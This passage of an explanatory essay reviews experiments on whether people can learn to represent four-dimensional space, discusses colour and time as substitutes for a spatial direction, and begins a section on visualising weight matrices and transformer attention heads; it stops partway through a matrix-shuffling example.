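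Ogmen and colleagues note that researchers in this field variously describe their subject as four-dimensional reasoning, intuition, judgement or representation. At a minimum, representation should mean that a person keeps track of positions in all four directions at once, in a form that helps with more than one kind of task.

### A maze with hot and cold turns

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) had five adults explore computer mazes at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each maze was a single corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angled bends. At the far end, the player had to turn until the crosshairs pointed at the start, which was out of sight. The program then displayed the angle between the player's direction and the true one, an error that averages 90 degrees for random pointing. The task tests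 path integration, the ability to keep track of a route's lengths and turns well enough to know the straight way back.

In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went hot or cold. Hot and cold were names for opposite directions along a fourth axis of space, at right angles to the other three. Players could only move forwards or backwards, so they had to turn to face each new corridor. Turning towards hot put the hot direction in front of them, just as turning left put the left in front of them.

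The program drew all this in perspective on a flat screen, where a bend towards hot looks like a dead end to a beginner. Aflalo and Graziano added a colour cue. Things to the hot side of the player looked redder, those to the cold side bluer, and those level with the player purple. A wall in four dimensions has to be a solid block, because it must stop a player at every height, width and "temperature". A red cube filling the corridor meant that the hot side was closed, and if the cube was missing, the corridor continued that way. The colour helped players see where to turn, though whether colour can behave like a real direction is a separate question.

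A player with no grasp of the fourth dimension could still point with an error well below 90 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player who ignores the first corridor and points perfectly at the start of the second. The three remaining corridors span only three dimensions, so ordinary spatial ability is enough to do this. If all the corridors are equally long, the true direction is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the simulated player points along (0, 1, 1, 1). The dot product is 3 and the lengths are 2 and √3, so the cosine is √3/2 and the error is 30 degrees. In the actual mazes, where corridors were three to six boxes long, the average error was 28 degrees. Another simulated player, whose three-dimensional pointing was as inaccurate as the first participant's, averaged 38 degrees.

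Aflalo and Graziano took 28 degrees as the best that three-dimensional ability could achieve. Four of the five people beat it.

| Participant | Runs in 4D mazes | Minutes in 4D mazes | Average error, first ten runs | Average error, last ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° |
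| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° |

The successful players improved in two stages. Participant 1 started at chance, reduced the error to about 46 degrees within 20 runs, made no progress for another 120, and then got it below 28 degrees. Participant 3 went through the same stages much faster, improving abruptly at about the thirtieth run. Aflalo and Graziano suggest that players first learned the keys and applied their three-dimensional skills, and later gained insight into the geometry of four dimensions. Participant 5 stopped before any such improvement, so nobody knows whether more practice would have helped.

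### A rule for finding the way back

The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang objected that people can do path integration by algebra, without representing four-dimensional space. Aflalo and Graziano had already argued that players weren't using a simple trick to handle the extra dimension, because every turn mixes the dimensions. A corridor that once ran ahead of the player may later run left, up or towards hot.

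But the design of these mazes limits the mixing. Suppose the corridors are 3, 4, 5 and 6 boxes long and the bends go left, up and hot. After the first corridor, the start is 3 boxes behind the player. Turning left puts it 3 boxes to the left, and the later turns up and towards hot don't change that. In the same way, the second corridor puts the start 4 boxes up, the third puts it 5 boxes towards hot, and the last puts it 6 boxes behind. So the player can locate the start using a rule, counting each corridor's length in the direction of the bend at its end and the last corridor's length backwards.

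To face the start, the player can turn about 153 degrees left, 31 degrees up and 33 degrees towards hot. Each angle comes from a flat right-angled triangle, so the player never needs to picture more than two dimensions.

Players don't even need to remember the lengths. They can treat all the corridors as equally long and always turn 135 degrees in the direction of the first bend, 35 degrees in the direction of the second and 30 degrees in the direction of the third. If every combination of lengths from three to six boxes is equally likely, the average error is about 12 degrees. (It is about 15 degrees if neighbouring corridors share their corner box.) An error of 12 degrees is far below 28 degrees and below the final scores of three of the four successful players. Participant 3's error was smaller still, so that player probably took the lengths into account.

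There is no evidence that anyone used this recipe, and Aflalo and Graziano acknowledge that they don't know the players' strategies. But the program displayed a score after every run, which would help someone find such a recipe by trial and error. An abrupt improvement could mean either that a player had found a rule or that the player had understood the geometry.

Two players also ended with smaller errors in four dimensions than in three, 15.7 against 17.0 degrees for participant 1 and 7.6 against 11.6 degrees for participant 3. This would be strange if they were struggling to extend an ordinary spatial skill. But in the three-dimensional mazes, three bends had to share two pairs of directions (left–right and up–down), so at least one pair came up twice and the simple rule failed. The four-dimensional mazes may have been easier in this respect, but averages of ten runs are too noisy to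 prove it.

The experiment shows that four people learned to take the fourth direction into account when pointing, since ignoring it would have added about 28 degrees of error. But beating the simulated players isn't enough to show that they represented the maze as a four-dimensional space.

### Distances, angles and hypervolumes

Ambinder and colleagues (2009) gave no feedback, which makes it harder for viewers to learn which cues lead to correct answers. In their experiment, which Ogmen and colleagues review, four adults saw irregular four-dimensional counterparts of the tetrahedron, each with five corners. The display showed successive slices of each shape, as if the viewer were travelling through it in the fourth direction. The viewers judged either the distance between two corners or an angle. Their answers correlated with the true values, with R² (the share of the variation in one that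 the other accounts for) between 0.29 and 0.81, depending on the person and the task.

*PySlice* (Flicker, 2004) describes a simpler, lower-dimensional version of this kind of experiment, in which people learned the shape of a four-sided figure by moving a narrow gap across it, seeing only a one-dimensional slice at a time. *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality* (Wang, 2009) reports that one experienced observer could judge four-dimensional distances from moving slices, rotating shapes or projections, without controlling the movement. A result from one practised person tells us little about what others could do, but it makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on a quirk of one display.

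Wang later pointed out a more basic weakness. Lengths are one-dimensional and angles are two-dimensional, even in a four-dimensional object. When the object is shown in slices, the distance between two corners is √(a² + b²), where a is how far apart they look in ordinary space and b is how far the viewer moves in the fourth direction between seeing one and seeing the other. If a is 3 and b is 4, the distance is 5, and someone who adds them instead gets 7. But over many shapes, the sums correlate strongly with the true distances. The correlation is 0.98 if a and b are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

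Ambinder and colleagues concluded that people did use information from the fourth dimension, and that they relied on primitive, short-lived visual imagery rather than algebra. They may be right, but people could also have combined one impression of length with another without doing algebra or picturing a four-dimensional shape. The correlations don't distinguish between these possibilities.

In 2014 Wang tested whether people could judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. A four-dimensional box with sides of 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, has a hypervolume of 120. Hypervolume was a sensible choice because no single length or angle determines it. Ogmen and colleagues report that three adults watched four-dimensional objects rotate and estimated their hypervolumes without feedback. Their estimates were significantly related to the actual values, with regression coefficients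 between 0.44 and 0.73.

Andrew Frank replied to Wang's article in the same issue of *Spatial Cognition & Computation* (volume 14) with a commentary on what he called "difficulties with demonstrations". Wang answered that the hypervolume experiment gave stronger evidence for four-dimensional representations. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the two disagreed about whether people need such representations to estimate hypervolume.

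Wang's evidence is stronger than the evidence from lengths and angles, but participants could still have used a shortcut, because objects with larger hypervolumes usually have larger three-dimensional shadows. For example, doubling a four-dimensional object's size in every direction multiplies its hypervolume by 16 and the volume of its shadow by 8. Someone who judged only the shadows would put such objects in the right order.

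To rule this out, an experimenter could include pairs in which the box with the larger hypervolume casts the smaller shadow. For instance, a box with sides of 4, 4, 4 and 1 has a hypervolume of 64, while a box whose four sides are all 3 has a hypervolume of 81. Projected along its short side, the first box casts a shadow with a volume of 64, compared with 27 for the second box, and its shadow is still slightly larger on average over all orientations. People who reliably chose the second box as having more hypervolume couldn't be judging by the size of the shadow, though they might still be estimating the four sides separately and multiplying them.

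### Handling a tesseract

Miwa and colleagues (2018) let people control their view of a tesseract. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the display projected the tesseract into three-dimensional space and gave each of its eight bounding cubes a different colour. It also showed the points at which parallel edges appear to converge, which people could move to change their view. After up to three hours of exploration, participants had to navigate between checkpoints in the four-dimensional space. One of the twelve participants dropped out, three did poorly, and eight reached at least 70 per cent of the checkpoints correctly.

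The researchers also used a colour-cube test, in which people saw four views of a coloured tesseract and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven of twelve people scored at least 70 per cent, three did poorly and two dropped out. With eight colours, 70 per cent is well above chance. But a person can narrow down the answer by elimination, which takes logic and attention but no sense of how the tesseract fits together. Opposite cubes of a solid tesseract are never visible together from outside, just as opposite faces of a solid die aren't, so any colour that shares a view with green can't be opposite it.

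In *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*, Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021) report a much larger experiment on whether people who already know the mathematics gain anything from handling a tesseract. They first tried the equipment on 22 people, who watched a short video about the fourth dimension and then spent five minutes turning a tesseract. Some used dials and a stereoscopic screen, and others used a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers.

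Their self-ratings show how easily people can feel they understand something better than their performance suggests. On a seven-point scale, the median answer to whether they knew what a hypercube was rose from 1 to 6 after the video alone. The headset group's rating rose again after the handling. But the headset group was not significantly better than 11 people with no preparation at telling drawings of genuine tesseracts from drawings of impossible ones. The screen group was, though Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the printed drawings looked more like what this group had seen.

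The main experiment included 22 people with a background in mathematics or physics and 48 without one. Everyone used a headset to judge whether each of 50 tesseracts was possible or impossible, with half of each kind, and to turn one tesseract until it matched another. They then spent ten minutes freely turning a tesseract and repeated both tests. When people called a tesseract possible, they were right 58 per cent of the time before this practice and 67 per cent after it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

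The two groups didn't differ significantly at first, but afterwards the experts scored 74 per cent and the others 64 per cent. The experts also improved from about 3.1 to 3.8 matches out of eight, while the others stayed at about 2.9. So knowing the theory gave people little immediate advantage, but it may have helped them learn from the experience.

The experiment had no group that took the tests twice without the ten minutes in between, so people may have improved because they had already practised the tests, particularly as the matching task used the same eight targets both times. The experts may have learned more from the first round. Viewers could also reject some impossible tesseracts by spotting an edge that is out of line, because in the kind of projection that Collins and colleagues used, the 32 edges of a genuine tesseract form four sets of eight parallel lines. One participant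 described slowly trying each axis in turn to find the one that worked. That sounds more like learning to use the controls than understanding the rotation.

### Moving shapes and mirror images

People can often tell that an object is rigid from how its image changes as it moves. *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, cited earlier as evidence about performance, tested whether people can also do this with four-dimensional objects. Six students, including one of the study's authors, wore a virtual-reality headset and saw two wireframe objects, one above the other. Both rotated, but one also changed shape. The students had three seconds to choose the rigid one, so guessing would be right half the time.

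The researchers excluded one student who scored 55 per cent. With a fixed viewpoint, the other five scored between 65 and 83 per cent overall. When they could move their heads, they scored between 90 and 100 per cent. The similar results for cubes and tesseracts are weak evidence, because with only five people a real difference could easily go undetected. With head movement, the difference in accuracy between the two shapes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and response times differed significantly.

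The non-rigid object made the same rotation as the rigid one, with some shearing and random deformation added, so a viewer might choose the object that moved more smoothly. *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* argues that people weren't relying on three-dimensional shape, because they did equally well however irregular the objects were. That argument addresses one shortcut, but not cues in the movement itself. Accuracy didn't improve from one session to the next, which suggests that people applied an ability they already had. The paper calls the result "3 1/2 D perception" because it found no evidence of a full experience of four dimensions.

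*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a recent master's thesis from Aalto University, includes a pilot experiment that is more informative about learning. The task is a four-dimensional version of a classic mental rotation test. People see two flat pictures of shapes built from tesseracts and decide whether they show the same shape from different angles or a shape and its mirror image. The shapes have to extend in all four dimensions, because a half turn through the fourth would make a three-dimensional shape match its mirror image, just as Möbius realised it would make a left hand match a right hand.

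When the shapes and viewpoints kept changing and people received no feedback, they scored close to chance. With immediate feedback on changing shapes, they scored reliably above chance. When they saw a single shape until it became familiar, they were nearly perfect, even without feedback.

People can become familiar with one shape without a general grasp of four-dimensional space. They could simply learn what a particular arm of the shape looks like in each version. The results with feedback are more interesting because the shapes were new, but people could still have learned some feature of the pictures that happened to go with the right answer. The experiment was a pilot, so it gives only a preliminary indication of how large these effects are. Still, the contrast suggests that success with one familiar tesseract may not carry over to other objects.

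### Rules and representations

Supporters can reply that using rules doesn't exclude spatial ability. Aflalo and Graziano never claimed that their players saw a fourth dimension. They leave open whether ordinary navigation depends on an internal map or on rules for handling spatial relationships. They suggest that the brain has general rules that practice can extend to new kinds of space. If so, spatial learning could consist of learning such rules, including one for the fourth dimension.

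*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It models how people compare three-dimensional objects seen from different viewpoints. The model first builds a spatial representation from the images and then derives a symbolic description of the object. If people do something similar, they rely partly on symbols even when rotating everyday objects, so it would be unfair to require a purely pictorial process in four dimensions.

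This reply is sound but incomplete, because it also matters how widely the rules apply. Someone who knows what each turn does to all four directions can use that knowledge in any maze, while someone who only knows to turn 135, 35 and 30 degrees can use it in one type of maze. Both might score well in Aflalo and Graziano's experiment. Once those turns become automatic, the second person arguably has a working intuition about those mazes, but not about four-dimensional space.

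Differences between people don't settle the question either. One of Aflalo and Graziano's five players never passed the three-dimensional limit, and a quarter of Miwa and colleagues' participants did poorly on each test. Ogmen and colleagues suggest that some people may need longer or different training, that only some may be able to learn four-dimensional representations, or that the ability may disappear early in childhood. But the differences could also arise because some people find a trick sooner than others. Most of the experiments had between three and twelve participants, often students, and such small samples can't distinguish these explanations.

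### What a decisive test would need

The most useful test would be whether people can do a four-dimensional task they haven't practised, which could begin with a new kind of maze. Suppose the corridors are 6, 3, 4, 5 and 4 boxes long, and the bends go hot, up, left and then hot again. Before the second turn towards hot, the start is 6 boxes to the player's hot side. The turn puts it 6 boxes ahead, and the last corridor takes the player 4 boxes closer. The start is then 2 boxes ahead, 3 up, 4 left and 5 towards hot. The rule for the original mazes would put it 4 behind, 3 up, 4 left and 11 towards hot, an error of about 40 degrees. A player who understood the turns should do much better, even without feedback on the new mazes.

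Even this could reflect a better learned rule for mazes. Stronger evidence would come from a task without corridors, such as telling new four-dimensional shapes from their mirror images. The same people would learn the mazes with feedback, then judge the shapes without feedback and with too little time to work out the answers on paper. A comparison group would train for just as long on three-dimensional mazes, so that any general benefit of practice with computer displays and mental rotation would appear in both groups. The test would also need to include shapes for which likely visual cues give the wrong answer.

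Ogmen and colleagues propose using brain scans to check whether activity in visual areas and the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in representing three-dimensional space, predicts people's performance or reports in four-dimensional tasks. They acknowledge that shortcuts would still be a problem, because activity that predicts success could come from whichever cue people use to succeed. The behavioural test would therefore still have to come before the scans.

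If people trained on four-dimensional mazes recognised mirror images better than the comparison group, a rule about corridors couldn't explain the result, and the case for a reusable representation of four-dimensional space would be much stronger. If they did no better, they might still have learned something about mazes, but there would be little reason to say they had learned to represent a fourth dimension.

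## Can colour or time stand in for a spatial direction?

Aflalo and Graziano tinted their mazes red and blue as a cue to a fourth direction, while Charles Howard Hinton says in *The fourth dimension* that his colour-names are "merely used as names". Colour can also replace the fourth direction altogether, so that an object's shade is its position along that direction. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried this in the late 1920s in *The Philosophy of Space and Time*. According to Rucker's *Geometry, Relativity, and the Fourth Dimension* (1977), Reichenbach asks us to imagine a three-dimensional world in which objects of different colours pass through one another. Two things collide only if they are in the same place and have the same colour, just as two points in four-dimensional space coincide only if all four coordinates match.

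### Taking two rings apart

The astronomer Johann Zöllner believed that the spirits at séances were four-dimensional beings. Rucker explains that Zöllner tried to prove this by bringing two solid wooden rings to a séance, one of alder and one of oak, and asking the spirits to link them without cutting either. The rings stayed unlinked, but Zöllner was right that they could be linked this way in four dimensions, and Reichenbach's colours make this easy to check. It is simplest to start with linked rings and take them apart.

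The first ring is a flat circle of radius 1 around the origin, with points (cos s, sin s, 0). The second ring has the same radius but stands upright, with its centre at (1, 0, 0) and points (1 + cos t, 0, sin t). It crosses the plane of the first ring at (0, 0, 0), which is inside the first ring, and at (2, 0, 0), which is outside, so the rings are linked. On the colour axis, red is 1, purple is 0 and blue is −1, and both rings are purple.

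1. The second ring turns red without moving, so its fourth coordinate goes from 0 to 1.
2. It slides 3 units along the first axis. After 1 unit, both rings occupy the spot (1, 0, 0), and a viewer sees them pass through each other. But the purple point is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the red one is (1, 0, 0, 1), so they are still 1 unit apart.
3. It turns purple again. It now crosses the plane of the first ring at 3 and 5 on the first axis, both outside the first ring, so the rings have come apart.

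Neither ring bends or breaks, and the two rings never get closer than they were at the start. At the start, every point of the first ring was at distance 1 from the nearest point of the second, because the squared distance was cos² s + sin² s = 1.

The same trick can untie a knotted rope while someone holds both ends. Burchard (1996), in *Re: sphereland*, suggested it to a correspondent who couldn't picture how a four-dimensional being would do this. Only a short stretch of rope has to change colour, but the colour must fade in and out gradually, because a sudden jump would be a break in the rope. Knill (2006), in *No knots in 4D*, uses the colours of the rainbow as the fourth coordinate and lets strands cross wherever their hues differ. One drawback is that hue runs around a colour wheel and returns to red, so hues of 0.02 and 0.98 look nearly identical even though they are almost as far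 apart as possible on a straight axis from 0 to 1. A scale from blue through purple to red avoids this problem.

Colours can also show that some objects can't be separated in four dimensions. Suppose a hollow purple ball of radius 1 is centred on the origin, and a loop has points (1 + cos t, 0, 0, sin t). In ordinary space the loop looks like a straight thread from the centre of the ball to a point outside. The thread is two overlapping strands, one red and one blue where they pass through the shell, so neither touches the purple shell. But somewhere inside the ball the loop has to pass through purple on its way from blue to red, and that purple spot can't cross the shell. Turning the whole loop red first doesn't help, because the blue strand would have to become purple where it passes through the shell. The loop and the ball are therefore linked, as two rings can be in three dimensions.

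### Five coordinates on a flat page

Colour can supply more than one extra coordinate. Mach reports in *Space and Geometry* that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann looked for things that resemble space and picked out colours. A computer screen makes each dot by mixing red, green and blue, so each dot has five coordinates, two for position and three for colour.

A weather station could plot each day as a dot, with temperature running across the page and humidity running up it. Air pressure could set the amount of red, wind speed the amount of green and rainfall the amount of blue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A day with high pressure, a light breeze and a little rain might have the colour (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which is a dull red. The dot encodes all five measurements, but to read three of them, a viewer has to work out the separate amounts of red, green and blue from a single colour. O'Reilly's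 *Color* answers "In theory, yes" to the question of whether colour can encode three dimensions.

Coloured points in ordinary space have six coordinates. Harvard University's *Untie a knot in four dimensions* (2018) describes a coloured knot as a path through three dimensions of position and three of colour. But if all the colours come from the rainbow, a single number, the hue, determines the amounts of red, green and blue, so colour adds only one dimension.

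### Playing a film again and again

Time can replace colour as the fourth direction when we untie a knot. *Why you cant tie knots in four dimensions* (University of Sydney, 2026) illustrates four-dimensional space as a film made of three-dimensional frames. One piece of rope slides past another in a future frame and then returns to the present, just as the second ring slid past the first while it was red. But the rope's movement also takes time, so if time already stands for the fourth direction, showing that movement requires a second time dimension.

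*Visualizing in 5 dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses time to represent two dimensions by playing a short film repeatedly and changing it slightly with each showing. The fourth coordinate is the moment within the film, and the fifth is the number of the showing.

The post's warm-up example is the surface of a four-dimensional ball. Mathematicians call this surface a three-dimensional sphere, because it takes three numbers to say where you are on it. The film shows what we would see if the ball crossed our space, except that each slice is a hollow sphere. It runs from time 0 to time 2, and the radius at time t is √(1 − (t − 1)²). The sphere grows very fast at first, reaching a radius of 0.44 at time 0.1 and 0.87 at time 0.5, then more slowly until it reaches its maximum radius of 1 at time 1.

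We can navigate this surface like a globe. The point that appears at time 0 is the south pole, and the point that vanishes at time 2 is the north pole. The full-sized sphere at time 1 is the equator, and the sphere at any other moment is a "line" of latitude, with every point on it the same distance from the south pole. A great circle through both poles looks like two opposite points that move outwards with the sphere as it grows and back in as it shrinks.

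The post's next exercise is to put the south pole somewhere else. If the poles are the points (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), both at time 1, the equator consists of the points whose first coordinate is 0. It appears as a circle that grows from a point and shrinks back to one over the entire film, whereas the old equator was a whole sphere that existed for an instant. A rotation turns one equator into the other, so they have the same shape and size, but they don't look alike on film.

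A series of films extends this to the surface of a five-dimensional ball. In each film, a sphere appears, grows, shrinks and disappears, but it appears later and stays smaller the further the film is from the middle of the series.

| Fifth coordinate | Point appears at | Largest radius | Point vanishes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
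| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 1.9 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.44 |

If each film lasts 4 seconds and the fifth coordinate rises by 0.1 from one film to the next, a viewer moves 0.1 units along the fourth direction in 0.2 seconds but takes 4 seconds to move as far along the fifth.

Films are better at showing how pieces join. In another of the post's examples, a sphere shrinks to a point and disappears, then a sphere appears after a pause. The equation x² + y² + z² = s² + c behaves like this when c is negative, where s is time within a film and c changes from film to film. When c is −1, the sphere vanishes at s = −1 and returns at s = 1. As c rises towards 0, the pause gets shorter. When c is 0, the sphere shrinks to a point and immediately grows again, and when c is 1, it only narrows to a radius of 1. Two separate pieces have merged into one, and a viewer only has to remember whether the sphere disappeared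 to notice this.

One reader of the post replied that turning a dimension into time gave them little idea of how the parts of an object fit together at once. They preferred to imagine about five spheres side by side, like frames on a strip of film, although this loses continuity. The post's author agreed that this seemed better for examples like the merging pieces. The same reader thought the biggest problem with all these techniques was that rotations involving more than one "level" of the picture don't look natural. A sphere hides this problem because it looks the same after any rotation.

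### Turning a length into a colour

Colour has the same problem with rotation. In ordinary space, we can turn an object to point in any direction and measure its length with the same ruler. Suppose a purple rod 1 unit long lies along the first axis, and we rotate it about one end towards the colour axis. The rod stays rigid, but after 45 degrees it looks 0.71 units long and shades from purple at the fixed end to most of the way to red at the other. After 90 degrees it looks like a single spot that contains every shade from purple to red.

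A pencil also shrinks to a dot when we point it at one eye, and nobody thinks it has got shorter. We have handled many pencils, so perhaps people could get used to the rod as well. But the pencil's hidden length is still in centimetres, and we could check it by reaching out. Whoever makes the display chooses how many centimetres the step from purple to red counts as. If it counts as 1 cm, a line from a purple point to a red point 1 cm to its right is 1.41 cm long and makes an angle of 45 degrees with the first axis. If it counts as 2 cm, the same line is 2.24 cm long and the angle is 63 degrees.

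The two rings can be separated under either choice, because Reichenbach's rule depends only on whether colours are the same. So colour can reliably show whether things touch, link or overlap even when the scale is arbitrary, but distances and angles that involve colour depend entirely on the scale.

This is a serious loss for a tesseract, whose edges are all the same length and meet at right angles. It matters less for the weather station, where distances depend on the choice of units and rotating temperature into air pressure means little however the data are displayed.

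Common colour scales also distort differences between colours. *Guidelines for use of the perceptual dimensions of color* describes perceptual errors in HLS, HSV and HSB, three colour models often used in software. For example, HLS gives pure yellow and pure blue the same lightness, although on a typical screen the yellow is about 13 times as bright.

A spot on a display can have only one colour at a time, so if two days had the same temperature and humidity, one dot would cover the other. Blending the dots can be worse, because red and green make yellow, which looks like a third day that isn't in the data. In the example of the loop caught in the ball, the red and blue strands would blend into purple at the shell, so the loop would appear to touch it.

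Time avoids this particular problem. Rucker imagines crushing the surface of a four-dimensional ball into an ordinary solid ball, as one could squash the two halves of a globe into the flat disc bounded by the equator. Two points then land on every spot inside the ball, one from each half. If colour were the fourth coordinate, each spot would need two colours at once. In the film, one point appears while the sphere is growing and the other while it is shrinking.

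### Recognising a rotated pattern

These difficulties might matter little if people could learn to treat colours as places. *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts*, an eLife study by Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, tested whether people recognise a rotated pattern when its dimensions aren't spatial. The 558 online participants learned to sort sequences of four items, drawn from a grid of 16, into three categories. For some people, the items were stars at different places on the screen. For others, they were shapes that varied in two features, such as colour and spikiness, or sounds that also varied in two features.

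Each category was a series of steps on the grid, for example north-east, west, south-east. Rotating this pattern a quarter turn gives north-west, south, north-east. With the shapes, a step north-east might change both colour and spikiness. In the first experiment, people trained only on unrotated patterns and then sorted rotated ones without feedback.

People could get every training item right by watching only the spikiness and learning that one category went up, down, up, down, but this shortcut would fail on rotated patterns. The researchers compared each person's answers with those expected from the shortcut, from a strategy using both dimensions, and from guessing. In the test with rotated patterns on the familiar grid, 35 of the 41 people in the spatial group who weren't guessing used both dimensions, compared with none of the 38 in the visual group and none of the 26 in the sound group.

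In the second experiment, people first practised with places on the screen and learned which place went with each shape or sound. The next day, 36 of 40 people who weren't guessing used both dimensions for shapes, and 29 of 37 did for sounds. Part of the improvement over the first experiment came from including some patterns rotated by a quarter turn in the training, which ruled out most one-feature shortcuts. People who learned to pair sounds with shapes instead of places are a better comparison, and they showed no such benefit. A third experiment left rotated patterns out of the first day's practice. After learning the places, 22 of 30 people used both dimensions for shapes and 16 of 32 did for sounds, compared with only 1 of 30 people who had learned to pair sounds with shapes.

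The pairing seems to have mattered more than the practice with spatial patterns. In a fourth experiment, which replaced that practice with an unrelated task, 12 of 19 people still used both dimensions for shapes, and 9 of 30 used both for sounds.

This is good evidence that people don't automatically treat colour as a direction they can rotate, and that learning to associate it with a place can help. It is less encouraging for seeing four dimensions, because the participants had two features and two free directions on the screen to put them in. A person looking at coloured objects in ordinary space has already used all three directions. They could still study one rotation at a time by drawing a flat diagram with one spatial direction and the colour scale as its axes. We can't tell from these experiments whether this would work, because no participant had to rotate a position into a colour.

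### Finding groups

Psychologists call two dimensions separable if people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, and integral if people tend to perceive them as one quality. Colour and location are nearly separable. Redness and yellowness are nearly integral, which is why the weather station's dull red dot is hard to separate into three measurements, although its position on the page is easy to read.

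The distinction also matters for rotation, because it affects how people judge the overall difference between two things. Differences along integral dimensions tend to combine roughly as in Pythagoras's theorem, while differences along separable dimensions tend to add up. When the rod has turned 45 degrees towards the colour axis, its ends differ by 0.71 in position and 0.71 in colour. Pythagoras's theorem gives the correct length of 1, but adding gives 1.41. The rod would therefore seem to grow as it turned to a viewer who adds the differences, even if the colour scale had been chosen perfectly.

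Finding clusters, groups of points that lie close together, is less demanding because a viewer has to notice a gap between two groups but doesn't have to measure it. Ware and Beatty (1988), in *Using Color Dimensions to Display Data Dimensions*, compared how well people could tell clusters apart by colour and by position, and concluded that colour is an effective extension of space for showing data. O'Reilly adds that people can detect differences in colour within 200 milliseconds, before they are conscious of paying attention.

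Ware and Beatty also found that people had trouble telling clusters apart in a few directions of the combined space of colour and position. A viewer could miss a real gap in one of those directions, so a single cloud of dots is weak evidence that the data have only one group. Ware and Beatty recommend looking at several views of the same data. For instance, if two groups of days differ only in wind speed and the difference in green is too faint to see, plotting wind speed across the page should reveal the gap.

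Colour is therefore useful for spotting groups, overlaps and things that have separated, but not for judging distances, angles or rotations. A computer can partly compensate by rotating the data and redrawing it, so that a direction that mixed position with colour in one view lies flat on the page in the next.

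## Do pictures of matrices show what a matrix does?

Some pictures of a weight matrix show its table of numbers, and others show how it turns one vector into another. A pattern in the table may reflect only the order of the rows or the choice of axes, so a viewer needs to know which patterns would remain if those changed.

### A grid, a sheet and a block

A heat map shows each number in the matrix as a coloured cell. The colour only labels the number, so nobody has to imagine rotating a length into a colour. Heat maps make zeros, stripes, blocks and unusually large numbers easy to spot, even in large matrices. At one pixel per cell, a 3,840 × 2,160 screen can show a square matrix with about 2,000 rows and columns. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has 26 million cells, about three times as many as the screen has pixels, so the software has to average neighbouring cells or leave some out.

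We can see what a matrix does by drawing a grid of squares before and after the matrix moves every point on it, as Chitrakar (2026) does in *Linear Algebra Intuition For Machine Learning*. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) moves the point (1, 0) to its first column, (2, 1), and the point (0, 1) to its second column, (0, 3). These two points determine the whole picture because the grid lines stay straight, parallel and evenly spaced. Each unit square becomes a parallelogram of area 6.

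The sheet shows stretching, turning and flattening at a glance, but four coloured cells don't. It also shows why the order of two matrices matters. A quarter turn followed by doubling the width sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), while doubling the width first sends it to (0, 2). But the picture works only for 2 × 2 matrices and, with more effort, 3 × 3 ones. Chitrakar's larger example is a 784 × 784 matrix for images of 28 by 28 pixels. Nobody can draw a sheet in 784 dimensions, though each column still gives the point where the matrix sends the unit vector for one pixel.

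*Inside the Matrix* (2023), a blog post from the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, draws the multiplication of two matrices as a block, with the two matrices on two of its faces and the result on a third. A line runs through the block from each cell of the result. Along that line, each number in one row of the left matrix is multiplied by the matching number in one column of the right matrix, and the products are added to fill the cell. Multiplying a 2 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 4 matrix makes a block of 24 products, which are summed in threes to give the 8 numbers in the result.

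### Inside an attention head

PyTorch uses these blocks to draw an attention head, part of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), the head multiplies the activation vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The head turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, uses them to average the values, and multiplies the average by a final matrix. PyTorch draws these six multiplications as joined blocks, so that the result face of one is an input face of the next.

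PyTorch shows the attention weights of one GPT-2 head processing a passage of 256 tokens. The weights form a triangular grid because no token can draw on later ones. The grid has a strong diagonal, showing that each token draws heavily on its near neighbours, and a filled left-hand column, showing that every token also draws on the first one. A head in the model's first layer instead spreads its weights very evenly. PyTorch warns that these pictures show a single passage, although heads tend to keep their characteristic patterns across samples.

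The block for this head's scores contains 256 × 256 × 64 products, or about 4 million, so the tool animates them one plane at a time. For a whole layer, PyTorch fills the matrices with random numbers and cuts each dimension to a quarter of its real size to reduce the load on the browser.

A block has three dimensions because matrix multiplication involves a row, a column and a position in the sum. The activation vectors still have 768 dimensions, and each appears as a line of 768 cells. So the block shows the calculation but not the 768-dimensional space. It shows very clearly which sizes have to match. For example, queries and keys must be equally long, whatever numbers they contain. The numbers appear as heat maps on the block's faces, with all the weaknesses of heat maps.

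### Shuffling rows and columns

The left-hand grid shows a matrix that blurs a row of six pixels by adding each pixel to its immediate neighbours. Dark cells are ones and light cells are zeros. The right-hand grid shows the same matrix with its rows and columns in a different order.

| In order | Shuffled |
|---|---|
| ■ ■ □ □ □ □ | □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ |
| ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | ■ □ ■ □ □ □ |
| □ ■ ■ ■ □ □ | □ ■ □ □ ■ □ |
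| □ □ ■ ■ ■ □ | ■ □ ■ ■ □ □ |
| □ □ □ ■ ■ ■ | □ ■ □ □ ■ ■ |
| □ □ □ □ ■ ■ | ■ □ □ ■ □ ■ |

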